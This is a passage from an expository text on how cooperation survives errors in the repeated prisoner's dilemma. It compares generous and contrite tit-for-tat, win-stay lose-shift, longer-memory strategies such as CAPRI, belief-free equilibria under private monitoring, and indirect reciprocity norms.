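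Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, showed that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. But Bendor also showed that random shocks can help certain nice strategies.

### How generous players replace tit-for-tat

In a 1992 *Nature* paper, Nowak and Sigmund tested whether generous tit-for-tat would evolve on its own, since a strategy can do well in a group without being one that evolution produces. They simulated a population of 100 strategies, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected. Strategies that scored well left more copies in the next generation.

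In their first runs, generous strategies took over, as they had hoped. Then they discovered that Nowak's home-made random number generator was biased and had been producing tit-for-tat too often. With the generator corrected, the population consistently ended up at always-defect. Making 1% of the starting population strict tit-for-tat players was enough to change the outcome.

In the runs that followed, Discover reports, defectors dominated for about 100 generations and tit-for-tat survived only as a small minority. By then the defectors had nearly wiped out the players they could exploit, and the tit-for-tat players, who did well with one another, began to spread. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced them and was firmly established by about generation 300. Sigmund compares tit-for-tat to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

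The payoffs explain why the generous players could not have done this alone. In a long game with 1% execution errors and a population of defectors and one kind of reciprocal player, tit-for-tat starts to spread once it makes up about 0.8% of the population. It earns almost as much against a defector as defectors earn against each other, and much more against its own kind. Generous tit-for-tat loses about a third of a point per round against a defector and also raises the defector's payoff, so it needs about 36% of the population before it can grow. These thresholds are only a rough guide to Nowak and Sigmund's runs, which included many other strategies, but the difference between them is very large.

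Once the defectors have gone, generous players gain the advantage over tit-for-tat players. A generous player among tit-for-tat players earns about 2.92 points a round, while the tit-for-tat players earn 2.25 from each other.

Sigmund did not expect the final state to last, because a richer set of strategies, such as ones with longer memories, could restart the process.

### Does forgiveness drift into unconditional cooperation?

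Even without new kinds of strategy, members of a generous population may become more and more forgiving until defectors can take over.

Without errors, unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance among generous players, as they can among tit-for-tat players, because everyone earns the same. Lesigang and colleagues show that this holds generally in the additive games they study. If a strategy that looks only at the partner's last move is a best reply to itself and always cooperates with itself, anyone who always cooperates with it also gets the highest payoff available.

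Errors do little to stop this drift. With 1% errors and g = 1/10, an unconditional cooperator earns 2.96 points from the residents, who earn 2.91 from one another, so selection favours more forgiveness. Near g = 1/3 both earn 2.97 and this advantage disappears. Selection therefore raises a population's generosity towards the safe limit but does almost nothing to keep it from going further.

Suppose that a share c of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3. Without errors, a defector earns 5c + 2.33(1 − c), which exceeds 3 once c passes one quarter. If the rest played strict tit-for-tat, c would have to pass one half. Generous players are less able than strict tit-for-tat players to protect a population that contains unconditional cooperators.

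*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports that cooperation in simulations is typically lost when reciprocal players drift into being too lenient. How often this happens depends on population size and how frequently new strategies appear.

In Nowak's model, each player meets a few randomly chosen partners, often just one. It then usually compares payoffs with another player and may copy that player's strategy, but with a small probability, the mutation rate, it adopts a random strategy instead. Nowak examined the drift in the donation game, an additive prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, with c set at 95% of b. This is a hard test because mutual cooperation leaves each player only slightly better off than mutual defection.

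In populations of 100, more mutation only shortened the periods of cooperation. In populations of 1,000, a moderate mutation rate of about 3 in 10,000 lengthened them to about 50,000 generations, roughly two and a half times as long as when mutation was very rare. Nowak attributes this to mutation maintaining a diverse mix of strategies in a large population, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. A small but steady supply of defectors probably contributes, because an unconditional cooperator loses more to each of them than a generous player does.

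Mutation also helped populations recover from defection. When mutation was rare, periods of defection lasted on the order of 100,000 generations because the population had to wait for a strategy like tit-for-tat to appear. These periods shortened to a few hundred generations at a mutation rate of about 5 in 1,000. With stronger selection, populations of 1,000 spent more than 90% of their time cooperating across a wide range of mutation rates.

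The drift objection is therefore right about the mechanism, but it does not show that forgiving populations must spend much of their time defecting. Earlier models often assumed small populations or very rare mutation, the conditions in which lost cooperation is hardest to regain. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had already found in 2023 that mutation promotes cooperation, but their simulations used at most 200 players.

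Nowak's result also depends on certain conditions. New strategies had to come disproportionately from the extremes, with some chances of cooperating close to 0 or 1. When Nowak drew those chances evenly from the whole range, many games stayed at low payoffs. Very strong selection also trapped populations in defection. Many of the runs used a minimum error rate of 1 in 10,000, and at around 1 in 100 some games no longer reached the maximum payoff.

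How much players forgive also depends on how they learn. In most models, they compare average payoffs over many interactions. In a study by Glynatsi and colleagues, described in Nowak's review, players instead judged a strategy by their most recent interactions. Cooperation still evolved, but with less generous strategies. When only the last interaction counted, the probability of forgiving could not exceed 1/2, however large the benefit of cooperation was relative to its cost.

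## Does it help to accept punishment, or to change course after a bad result?

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, whereas contrite tit-for-tat relies on whoever made the mistake to restore cooperation. It punishes every unprovoked defection by the other player but accepts punishment for its own accidental ones. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that brought a good payoff and changes one that brought a bad payoff, regardless of who was to blame.

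### Good and bad standing

A contrite player has to tell an offence from a punishment, and a defection looks the same in both cases. Robert Sugden dealt with this in a 1986 book by giving each player a standing, good or bad, which both players keep track of. Everyone starts in good standing. Boerlijst and colleagues set out how it changes:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing afterwards, whatever happened before.
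- A player who defects stays in good standing only if it was in good standing already and its partner was not.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. Otherwise it cooperates.

Suppose Ann and Ben both follow this rule and Ann defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) | Standing afterwards |
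|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both good |
| 2 | D (by mistake) | C | 5, 0 | Ann bad, Ben good |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | Both good |
| 4 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both good |

Ben's defection in round 3 doesn't count against him because Ann was in bad standing. Ann regains her good standing by cooperating while he punishes her, so neither has anything to punish in round 4. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, Ann would have defected in round 4, copying Ben's defection from round 3, and the feud would have begun.

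The mistake costs each player one point, since each collects 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 where cooperation would have brought 6. If each player slips with probability ε per round, there are about 2ε slips a round between them, so each averages about 3 − 2ε. That is 2.98 points at a 1% error rate. (The estimate ignores the rare cases in which a second slip interrupts the recovery.)

### Why punishing and accepting punishment both pay

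Selten and Hammerstein objected that under tit-for-tat, a player who ought to punish would usually do better not to. Contrition removes this problem. In round 3 Ben gets 5 points by punishing Ann and would get only 3 by not punishing her, and cooperation resumes in round 4 either way.

Ann also does best to follow the rule. If she accepts the punishment, she gets 0 and then 3 in every later round. If she defects again, she gets 1, but she stays in bad standing and faces the same choice in the next round. Accepting at once is better whenever the probability w of another round is above 1/3.

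She could also defect on purpose and then act contrite. That earns 5 and then 0, while steady cooperation earns 3 and then 3, so defecting leaves her worse off when w is above 2/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat.

When w is above 2/3, any departure from the rule therefore lowers the player's payoff in every situation that an execution error could produce. This is the basic reason contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable when such errors are rare, as Sugden showed, and why the modified tit-for-tat in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* is stable too.

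Even unconditional cooperators do slightly worse in a contrite population than the contrite players themselves. With an error rate of 1%, they earn about 2.96 points a round, while contrite players earn 2.98 from one another. The difference arises when a contrite player defects by mistake, because an unconditional cooperator doesn't punish it and so misses the 5 points for doing so. This small disadvantage works against the drift towards unconditional cooperation that threatens generous populations.

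At a 1% error rate, defectors earn about 1.07 points a round against contrite tit-for-tat, no more than against the ordinary kind. In *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, a seminar paper from Delft University of Technology, Timmermans (2021) compared several strategies across a range of noise levels and payoffs. Contrite tit-for-tat was always safe from exploiters, whereas generous tit-for-tat was safe only when the payoffs favoured cooperation strongly enough.

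### After a misreading

Now suppose Ann cooperates in round 2 and Ben misreads her move as a defection. Each keeps a separate record of who is in good standing.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) | Ann's record | Ben's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both good | Ann bad |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | Ben bad | Both good |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | Both good | Ann bad |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 | Ben bad | Both good |

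In round 3 Ben believes he is punishing an offence, and he thinks the matter is settled when Ann cooperates. Ann believes he has attacked her without cause, so she punishes him in round 4, and he takes this for a second offence. The result is an ordinary retaliation cycle, and Boerlijst and colleagues trace the same sequence.

A contrite player who never slips is always in good standing by its own record, so it never has a reason to be contrite. If misreadings are the only errors, it therefore makes the same moves as tit-for-tat and has the same long-run average of 2.25 points.

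Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that people may often not know they have erred. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of cooperation between parties with conflicting accounts of the past, describes a similar deadlock in political disputes. Each side thinks it is owed an apology and has nothing to apologise for.

How much this matters depends on the mix of errors. If errors are rare and one in ten is a misreading, two contrite players still average about 2.90 points a round. The average falls to about 2.56 if half the errors are misreadings. Misreadings do more damage than execution errors because the players recover from an execution error in two rounds, but a misreading starts a feud that lasts until another error ends it.

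### Win-stay, lose-shift

With the payoffs used here, win-stay, lose-shift treats 5 and 3 as good results and 1 and 0 as bad ones. In memory-one notation it is (1, 0, 0, 1), so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. In a 1993 *Nature* paper, Nowak and Sigmund reported its unexpected success in simulations of evolving populations. They attributed this to its ability to correct occasional mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators.

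If Ann defects by mistake and both players use this rule, they recover through one round of mutual defection.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | D (by mistake) | C | 5, 0 | |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 | Ann repeats a good result; Ben changes after a bad one |
| 4 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both change after a bad result |

Ann earns 6 points over rounds 2 and 3, the same as if she had cooperated. Ben earns 1 point instead of 6. A player therefore loses nothing from its own slips and 5 points from each of its partner's, so it averages about 3 − 5ε points per round, or 2.95 at 1% errors.

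A misreading sets off the same sequence one round later. If Ben misreads Ann's cooperation in round 2, he defects in round 3, both defect in round 4 and both cooperate in round 5. Neither player needs to know who made the mistake. The kind of error also has little effect on generous tit-for-tat but a large effect on contrite tit-for-tat, as these averages for two players with the same strategy show.

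| Strategy | 1% execution errors | 1% perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one defection in three) | 2.97 | 2.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 |

These figures hold only while errors are rare. With 10% perception errors, two win-stay, lose-shift players average about 2.60. Boyd and Mathew similarly note that nobody had shown win-stay, lose-shift or generous tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation when misperceptions are frequent.

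Win-stay, lose-shift players also start exploiting unconditional cooperators because of an error. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by accident and its partner keeps cooperating, the player earns 5 points, so it keeps defecting until another error occurs. In a long game with 1% errors, an unconditional cooperator earns only about 1.5 points a round against such a player. This makes it very hard for unconditional cooperators to spread, which protects the population from the defectors who would follow them.

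### The weakness against constant defectors

Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a partner who always defects, because it keeps switching between cooperation, which earns it 0, and defection, which earns it 1. It averages half a point a round, while the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, as much as each player earns when both cooperate.

That equality happens to hold for these payoffs, and it makes win-stay, lose-shift unstable. Boerlijst and colleagues give the general condition for the strategy to be stable as T + wP < R + wR, which compares defecting once with cooperating throughout. Here this means 5 + w < 3 + 3w, which is false for every w below 1. Since Ann lost nothing by her accidental defection, a player loses nothing by a deliberate one either, and gains if the game might stop before the next round.

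Errors make matters slightly worse for win-stay, lose-shift. At a 1% error rate in a long game, a defector does better than a win-stay, lose-shift player whichever strategy is common. In a population of win-stay, lose-shift players, a defector earns 2.985 points a round, while the others earn 2.951 from one another. In a population of defectors, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.54, while the defectors earn 1.03.

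Lowering the temptation T to 3.5 changes the result. The defector then averages only 2.25 against win-stay, lose-shift, and the strategy is stable for any w above 1/4.

Boerlijst and colleagues tested both sides of this boundary by simulating evolving populations in which every strategy could use the players' standings. They ran 100 simulations for each value of the temptation T, all starting with unconditional defectors. The only errors were execution errors, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. With T = 3.5, 71 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it, and 20 with win-stay, lose-shift or its relatives. The other nine ended with Weakling, which cooperates only when it is in bad standing and so alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

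With T = 5.5, contrite tit-for-tat and its relatives won 79 of the 100 runs. Remorse won the other 21, and win-stay, lose-shift won none. Remorse cooperates only if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. Apart from the borderline case, it is stable exactly when win-stay, lose-shift is not. It recovers from an execution error in three rounds, but after a misreading, two Remorse players average only 1.75 points.

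Contrite tit-for-tat succeeded in these runs only because there were no perception errors. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that it cannot persist when such errors occur. For that case they propose Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift that cooperates again only after two rounds of mutual defection. The longer punishment lowers a defector's payoff enough to deter defection. With the payoffs used here, Prudent Pavlov is stable if w is above about 0.62, and it recovers from both kinds of error. A constant defector can still exploit it in one round out of three.

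### Which remedy suits which partners?

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift when players make random errors in carrying out their choices. It uses tournaments, theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which high-scoring strategies become more common over time and the others decline.

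The best way to cope with noise depended on the other players. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Against players who had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

Long-run payoffs against particular partners suggest why. Each figure below is what the player named on the left earns per round with 1% execution errors.

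| Player | Contrite partner | Tit-for-tat partner | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.54 | 1.02 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one in three) | 2.95 | 2.92 | 0.69 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.34 | 2.25 | 0.54 |

Ordinary tit-for-tat, for example, has not adapted to noise. If Ann is contrite and Ben plays tit-for-tat, her own slips do little harm, because she accepts his punishment and he then copies her cooperation. But when Ben slips, Ann punishes him, he copies the punishment, and she treats that as a new offence. Contrition repairs a partner's mistake only if the partner is contrite too. A generous Ann could end the feud whoever began it, which is why generosity earns 0.38 points a round more than contrition against tit-for-tat.

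Generosity puts Ann at a small disadvantage when Ben is contrite. If he defects by mistake, she sometimes forgives him and misses the 5 points she could have earned by punishing him. If she defects by mistake, she may take his deserved punishment for an attack and retaliate. Contrition also loses less than generosity does against defectors.

Win-stay, lose-shift comes last in every column. Paired with tit-for-tat, it falls into a repeating three-round pattern in which each player exploits the other once and both defect once. Nowak and Sigmund's result, which seems to conflict with this one, comes from a different kind of test. Win-stay, lose-shift does well once most of the population plays the same way and the temptation to defect is moderate. A newcomer among tit-for-tat players and defectors has neither advantage. Boerlijst and colleagues add that win-stay, lose-shift, like generous tit-for-tat,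 needs help from another strategy to get started among defectors. They find that contrite tit-for-tat can invade without help, and does so as well as tit-for-tat.

Wu and Axelrod's ranking concerns execution errors, and it would be a mistake to apply it where players misread each other, because contrition would lose its main advantage there.

### Remembering more than one round

More elaborate rules might combine quick recovery with protection from exploitation. Tournaments between many different strategies provide some evidence for this. Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 272 strategies, most of them written long after 1980. With 1% noise, tit-for-tat came 70th, but the best of Axelrod's original entries came fifth. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more sophisticated entries were too complex for the original, error-free conditions, and that their extra mechanisms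 became useful when errors occurred.

Yi, Baek and Choi searched for such rules in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. They checked all 65,536 non-random strategies with two rounds of memory and kept those that met three criteria. The strategy had to cooperate almost all the time with a copy of itself when execution errors were rare. It had to earn clearly more than an unconditional cooperator when the two met, so that such cooperators could not spread by drift. It also had to prevent any partner from exploiting it repeatedly.

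No strategy that remembers only one round passes all three, but four that remember two rounds do. These four differ only in what they do after both players make a mistake in the same round. Yi and his colleagues chose the one that also recovers from these simultaneous mistakes and named it TFT-ATFT. It normally plays tit-for-tat. After defecting by mistake, it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of its partner's last move, until cooperation returns or the partner has defected twice in a row while TFT-ATFT cooperated.

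Suppose Ann and Ben both play TFT-ATFT, and Ann defects by mistake while Ben cooperates. In the next round, Ann does the opposite of Ben's last move and defects again, while Ben defects to punish her first defection. Ann then does the opposite of his defection and cooperates, while Ben defects to punish her second. In the following round, Ann cooperates again and Ben copies her previous move, so both cooperate. Each player loses 3 points from this isolated mistake, compared with 1 point under contrite tit-for-tat.

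The partner can't abuse this procedure because only the player's own mistake sets it off, so a player can announce such a rule in advance without becoming exploitable, which isn't true of tit-for-two-tats. *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) had already described strategies of this kind, which normally play tit-for-tat and start a recovery path only after an error. Yi and his colleagues also put TFT-ATFT into a simulated population with the 16 memory-one strategies that do not randomise, and it took over almost completely from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures.

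Ann's second defection looks perverse, and it is unnecessary with a third round of memory. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search the roughly 18 billion billion strategies with three rounds of memory. About 4.3 trillion passed the same three tests. Roughly a fifth of those recover as a contrite player does, with the player at fault accepting one punishment.

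Murase and Baek singled out one that people can state in words. They called it CAPRI, after its five rules:

1. **C**ooperate while both players are cooperating.
2. **A**ccept punishment after your own mistaken defection.
3. **P**unish a partner's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once.
4. **R**ecover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. **I**n all other cases, defect.

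Accepting punishment safely takes three rounds of memory. Suppose Ann remembers only two. Ben defects on purpose, she punishes him while he cooperates, and he defects again as she returns to cooperation. Ann now remembers defecting against a cooperator and then cooperating while he defected. She would remember the same thing if she had defected by mistake and been punished for it, so she accepts his defection as punishment and cooperates again. Ben can repeat this forever, defecting twice for every round in which he lets her punish him, and average 3.33 points a round to her 1.67. If Ann remembered a third round, she would know that Ben defected first.

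Standing solves the same problem by recording whether each player is in good or bad standing, the only fact about the past that matters. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no fixed number of remembered moves can fully replace this record. In a long run of alternating defections, only the player who began it is in bad standing, and a player with a limited memory eventually forgets who began it.

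CAPRI's last rule gives it a weakness of its own. If Ann slips and then slips again when she should be accepting punishment, the history no longer fits any of the first four rules, so both players defect. They keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident, which takes about 50 rounds on average at a 1% error rate. Contrite tit-for-tat would need only one more round of punishment.

Both of these longer-memory rules were designed for execution errors and assume that the players share an accurate record of past moves. Yi and his colleagues argue that TFT-ATFT can also survive misreadings if they are much rarer than execution errors. A single misreading still starts the familiar alternation of punishments, because neither player recognises a mistake of its own, and the alternation lasts until an accidental move ends it.

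## What if players cannot know what others saw?

Contrition fails after a misreading because Ann and Ben have different records of the same round. An error that both could see would do much less harm. Suppose a referee watches them play and announces each move to both, but gets one announcement in a hundred wrong. Ann cooperates and the referee announces that she defected. She knows this is false, but also that Ben heard it. If both apply contrite tit-for-tat to the announcements, she cooperates in the next round while he punishes her, and after that both cooperate.

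Under what economists call public monitoring, the signals may be wrong, but every player sees the same ones. Under private monitoring, as with the lost e-mail, each player sees only its own. The standard example, used in Heller's *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (2017), is a cartel in which each firm sees only its own sales. If a firm's sales fall, a rival may have secretly offered its customers a lower price, or customers may simply have bought less. If the firm retaliates, the rival cannot tell whether this is a punishment or an attack, because it doesn't know that the firm's sales fell.

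### Why a private signal is hard to act on

Suppose Ann and Ben plan to cooperate in round 1 and to punish any defection they observe. Ben observes one. If he trusts Ann to follow the plan, he must conclude that his signal is wrong. She has almost certainly seen him cooperate, so he expects her to cooperate again. Punishing her would start a feud, and ignoring the signal would do him no harm, so in a long game he does better to ignore it. But if Ann can work this out, she can defect in round 1 and expect no punishment.

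A public signal can coordinate the players even when it is false. With the referee, Ben could also work out that the announcement was wrong, but he would still punish Ann because she heard it too and is ready to accept the punishment. That earns him 5 points instead of 3 and ends the matter.

In Heller's summary, Hitoshi Matsushima proved in 1991 that if players' errors are independent and players ignore any part of their private history that no longer affects payoffs, the only equilibrium without randomising is permanent defection. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Randomising can avoid this outcome, because a player who sometimes defects on purpose gives the partner a reason to take a bad signal seriously.

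The inference gets harder as the game goes on. To find a best reply, a player normally has to work out the probability of everything the partner may have done and seen, as Olszewski (2007) points out in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. Each round adds one of four combinations of a move and a signal to a player's private history, so after ten rounds Ann could have any of more than a million histories, and her next move may depend on which one she has.

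### Making the partner indifferent

Ben can spare Ann this calculation by playing so that she earns the same whether she cooperates or defects. Her choice then no longer depends on what he has seen. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) shows how generous tit-for-tat does this in an additive game, where a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b.

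Each signal is correct with probability p > 1/2. Ben cooperates with probability r<sub>good</sub> after a signal of cooperation and r<sub>bad</sub> after a signal of defection. In ordinary generous tit-for-tat, r<sub>good</sub> = 1 and r<sub>bad</sub> = g.

If Ann cooperates instead of defecting, she pays c now. The chance that Ben gets a good signal rises from 1 − p to p, so the chance that he cooperates in the next round rises by (2p − 1)(r<sub>good</sub> − r<sub>bad</sub>). His cooperation is worth b to her, and the next round takes place with probability w. She is indifferent when the cost equals the expected gain:

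c = w(2p − 1)(r<sub>good</sub> − r<sub>bad</sub>)b

r<sub>good</sub> − r<sub>bad</sub> = c / [w(2p − 1)b]

Kayaba and his colleagues call the difference on the left the retaliation intensity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores the signal.

Ann must be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting because generous tit-for-tat requires her to cooperate in some rounds and defect in others, and she is willing to do both only if neither gives her a higher payoff. If Ben retaliated a little more, she would do better by cooperating in every round, including those in which her strategy requires her to punish him, and Ben could then defect freely. If he retaliated a little less, she would always defect. The equilibrium therefore lies exactly at the upper limit of safe forgiveness. Selten and Hammerstein's objection to tit-for-tat applies to any harsher version.

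The condition does not depend on what a player believes about the partner's signals. Kayaba and colleagues note that it is the same under public monitoring, so these players lose nothing by being unable to compare signals. Ordinary tit-for-tat meets the condition only if c happens to equal w(2p − 1)b.

### Why better signals call for milder retaliation

Accuracy appears in the bottom half of the formula, so the required retaliation falls as accuracy rises. Kayaba and colleagues used c = 10, b = 55 and w = 29/30 in their experiment. Mutual cooperation paid 60 points a round and mutual defection 15. For players who always cooperate after a good signal, the formula gives these long-run results:

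| Accuracy of signals | Retaliation intensity | Chance of forgiving a bad signal | Cooperation | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.94 | 6% | 54% | 39.2 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 62% | 88% | 54.8 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 76% | 97% | 58.7 |
| 100% | 0.19 | 81% | 100% | 60.0 |

Ben has to punish a bad signal more harshly when signals are less accurate, although most people would expect to punish more readily when they are surer of the offence. The punishment here serves only to deter Ann, and its effect depends on how much her own conduct changes Ben's response. With 60% accuracy, defecting raises the chance of a bad signal only from 40% to 60%, so Ben has to react strongly to each one. With 90% accuracy, it raises the chance from 10% to 90%, and a mild reaction is enough.

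With more accurate signals, innocent players set off fewer false alarms and are less likely to be punished for each one. A cooperator loses the partner's cooperation through a false alarm in about 38% of rounds at 60% accuracy, but in only about 2% at 90%. *Behavioral Approach to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, 2013), an earlier version of the work, identifies this punishment of cooperators as the loss specific to imperfect monitoring. If players with 90% accuracy kept the intensity of 0.94 suited to 60% accuracy, they would cooperate only about 62% of the time. Below about 59% accuracy, even certain retaliation would not deter defection in this game.

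Self-interested players are predicted to need less retaliation to sustain an equilibrium when signals are more accurate, but the people in the experiment retaliated more.

### Equilibria that need no beliefs

Game theorists call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the partner's private history is. Heller explains that if Ann learned everything Ben had seen, she would have no reason to change her plans.

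Michele Piccione used such equilibria in a 2002 article to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect private monitoring. Under a folk theorem, if players are patient enough, some equilibrium comes close to any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Ely and Välimäki (1999) reached the result with a much simpler construction in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which also appeared as an article in 2002.

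Their approach also covers games that aren't additive, including the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. There the gain from defecting depends on the partner's move, so to keep Ann indifferent, Ben has to base his probability of forgiving on his own last move. Suppose he always cooperates after seeing cooperation. In a long game with a misreading rate of ε, he makes her indifferent by forgiving an observed defection with probability 1 − 2/(3 − 7ε) if he cooperated in that round, and 1 − 1/(3 − 7ε) if he defected.

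| Misreadings per player | Forgives after cooperating | Forgives after defecting | Points each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 67% | 3.00 |
| 1% | 32% | 66% | 2.98 |
| 5% | 25% | 62% | 2.89 |
| 10% | 13% | 57% | 2.75 |

The first row contains the familiar limit of one in three. Ben can again forgive more when the signals are clearer. This rule no longer works when more than one move in seven is misread, because the first probability would have to be negative.

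The folk theorem also covers arrangements that favor one player. Olszewski constructs an equilibrium in which one player can defect unpunished in just under half the rounds, while the other must keep cooperating to avoid punishment. The theorem shows that private signals need not prevent cooperation, but it doesn't predict that players will cooperate. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, found that belief-free strategies cannot yield a folk theorem in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even as noise vanishes.

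Players need another method when signals are very inaccurate. In 2004 Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma that holds however poor the signals are, provided they are independent and carry some information. Each player reviews many rounds as a block, tolerates a certain number of bad signals, and punishes at length if there are too many. With 60% accuracy, a steady cooperator produces about 400 bad signals in 1,000 rounds and a steady defector about 600. Chance typically moves these totals by only 15 or so, so the two are easy to tell apart. The drawback is that a cheat may go unpunished for a long time.

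### Why punish if it makes no difference?

These equilibria depend on players being indifferent between their options, which is also their weakness. Ben is willing to forgive Ann with exactly the right probability, but he has no reason to prefer doing so, because he would earn as much by forgiving everything or by never cooperating again.

Heller shows that this lets unconditional defectors spread through a population. Players who follow the rule above with 1% misreadings earn 2.98 points a round from one another, and a defector also earns 2.98 from them, since every strategy does. When two defectors meet, each earns 1 point, but a rule-follower who meets a defector earns only about 0.5. Defectors therefore do as well as rule-followers against rule-followers and better than them against defectors, which gives defectors the advantage in any mixture. The advantage is tiny while defectors are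 rare and grows as they spread.

Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it repeats an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a series of small invasions can move a population from any of the unstable equilibria to permanent defection, where it stays.

If the players forgave slightly less, defectors would lose, but unconditional cooperators would then do better than players who punish. As unconditional cooperators spread, the threat of punishment would weaken.

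Exact indifference is also fragile when players differ. In the game of Kayaba and colleagues, an intensity of 0.235 makes a partner indifferent if they put the chance of another round at 29/30 and receive signals that are 90% accurate. A partner who puts that chance at 0.9 would need an intensity of 0.253 to be indifferent, so at 0.235 they would always defect. *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games* looks for strategies that stay optimal when players' patience varies somewhat. This requirement makes randomising hard to sustain, and it becomes more restrictive as monitoring worsens, because randomising matters most when signals are private.

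A third objection, which Olszewski attributes to Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, is about why players randomise. John Harsanyi had justified randomising by supposing that each player has small private reasons that decide which action they choose. Bhaskar and his colleagues question whether this explanation applies to belief-free equilibria.

Sugaya and Takahashi, however, found in 2013 that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how the signals work. Heller combines this with his own result and concludes that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands small changes in both the signals and opponents' behavior.

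That conclusion depends on how correlated the players' signals are. If Ann's and Ben's signals are almost perfectly correlated, each can guess what the other saw, and some cooperative equilibria are evolutionarily stable. Talking also helps. In models by Compte and by Kandori and Matsushima, players publicly report what they saw after each stage, which turns private signals into a shared record. A player's report never affects that player's own payoff, so lying brings no advantage. The players then have strict incentives to cooperate and punish, and are indifferent only about whether to report truthfully. Heller leaves open whether any arrangement without communication could make cooperation stable when signals are independent. If none can, he suggests, firms with poorly correlated information would have to talk to each other to collude, which would matter for antitrust law.

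### One misreading and many observers

So far only Ann and Ben have watched each other. In a larger group, people also respond to how others have treated third parties, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. They usually study it with a version of the donation game in which one player, the donor, chooses whether to help another, the recipient, while others watch. The observers then judge the donor as good or bad, and this affects who will help the donor later.

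A social norm in these models consists of an action rule for whom donors should help and an assessment rule for how observers should judge donors. In 2004 Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched the possible norms and found eight that sustain cooperation and resist invasion, now known as the leading eight. Under all of them, observers judge a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one. A good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. This is close to Sugden's idea of standing, applied to a whole community.

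Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public. One observer watches each interaction and tells everyone else, so everyone shares the same judgment, even when it is mistaken. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, asked what happens when observers judge for themselves.

Under Stern Judging, one of the leading eight, a donor should help good people and refuse bad ones, and anyone who does otherwise is bad. For example, Ann, Ben, Carl and Dana might all start out judging one another good. Ann helps Ben, but Carl misreads this as a refusal, which is the only mistake anyone makes, and decides that she is bad. Ben later helps Ann. Dana approves, but Carl sees Ben helping a bad person and decides that Ben is bad too. When Carl meets Ann, he refuses to help her, as the norm requires. Dana sees him refuse a good person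 and decides that he is bad.

These disagreements persist because, under Stern Judging, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the donor's action fits the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Carl and Dana will therefore agree about the donor only if they already agree about the recipient, unless exactly one of them misreads the action, which reverses the result. Agreement passes from person to person just as cooperation passes back and forth between two tit-for-tat players, and the arithmetic is the same. Any positive error rate eventually leaves two observers agreeing only half the time.

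Hilbe and his colleagues found this in simulations with 90 players, a 90% chance of observing a donor's action and a 5% chance of misperceiving it. A third of the players followed one of the leading eight, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. Players using Stern Judging ended up assigning reputations at random and regarded half the defectors as good. Players using Judging, an even stricter norm, ended up regarding everyone as bad, because under that norm a bad donor can recover only by helping someone good, and eventually no good players remain.

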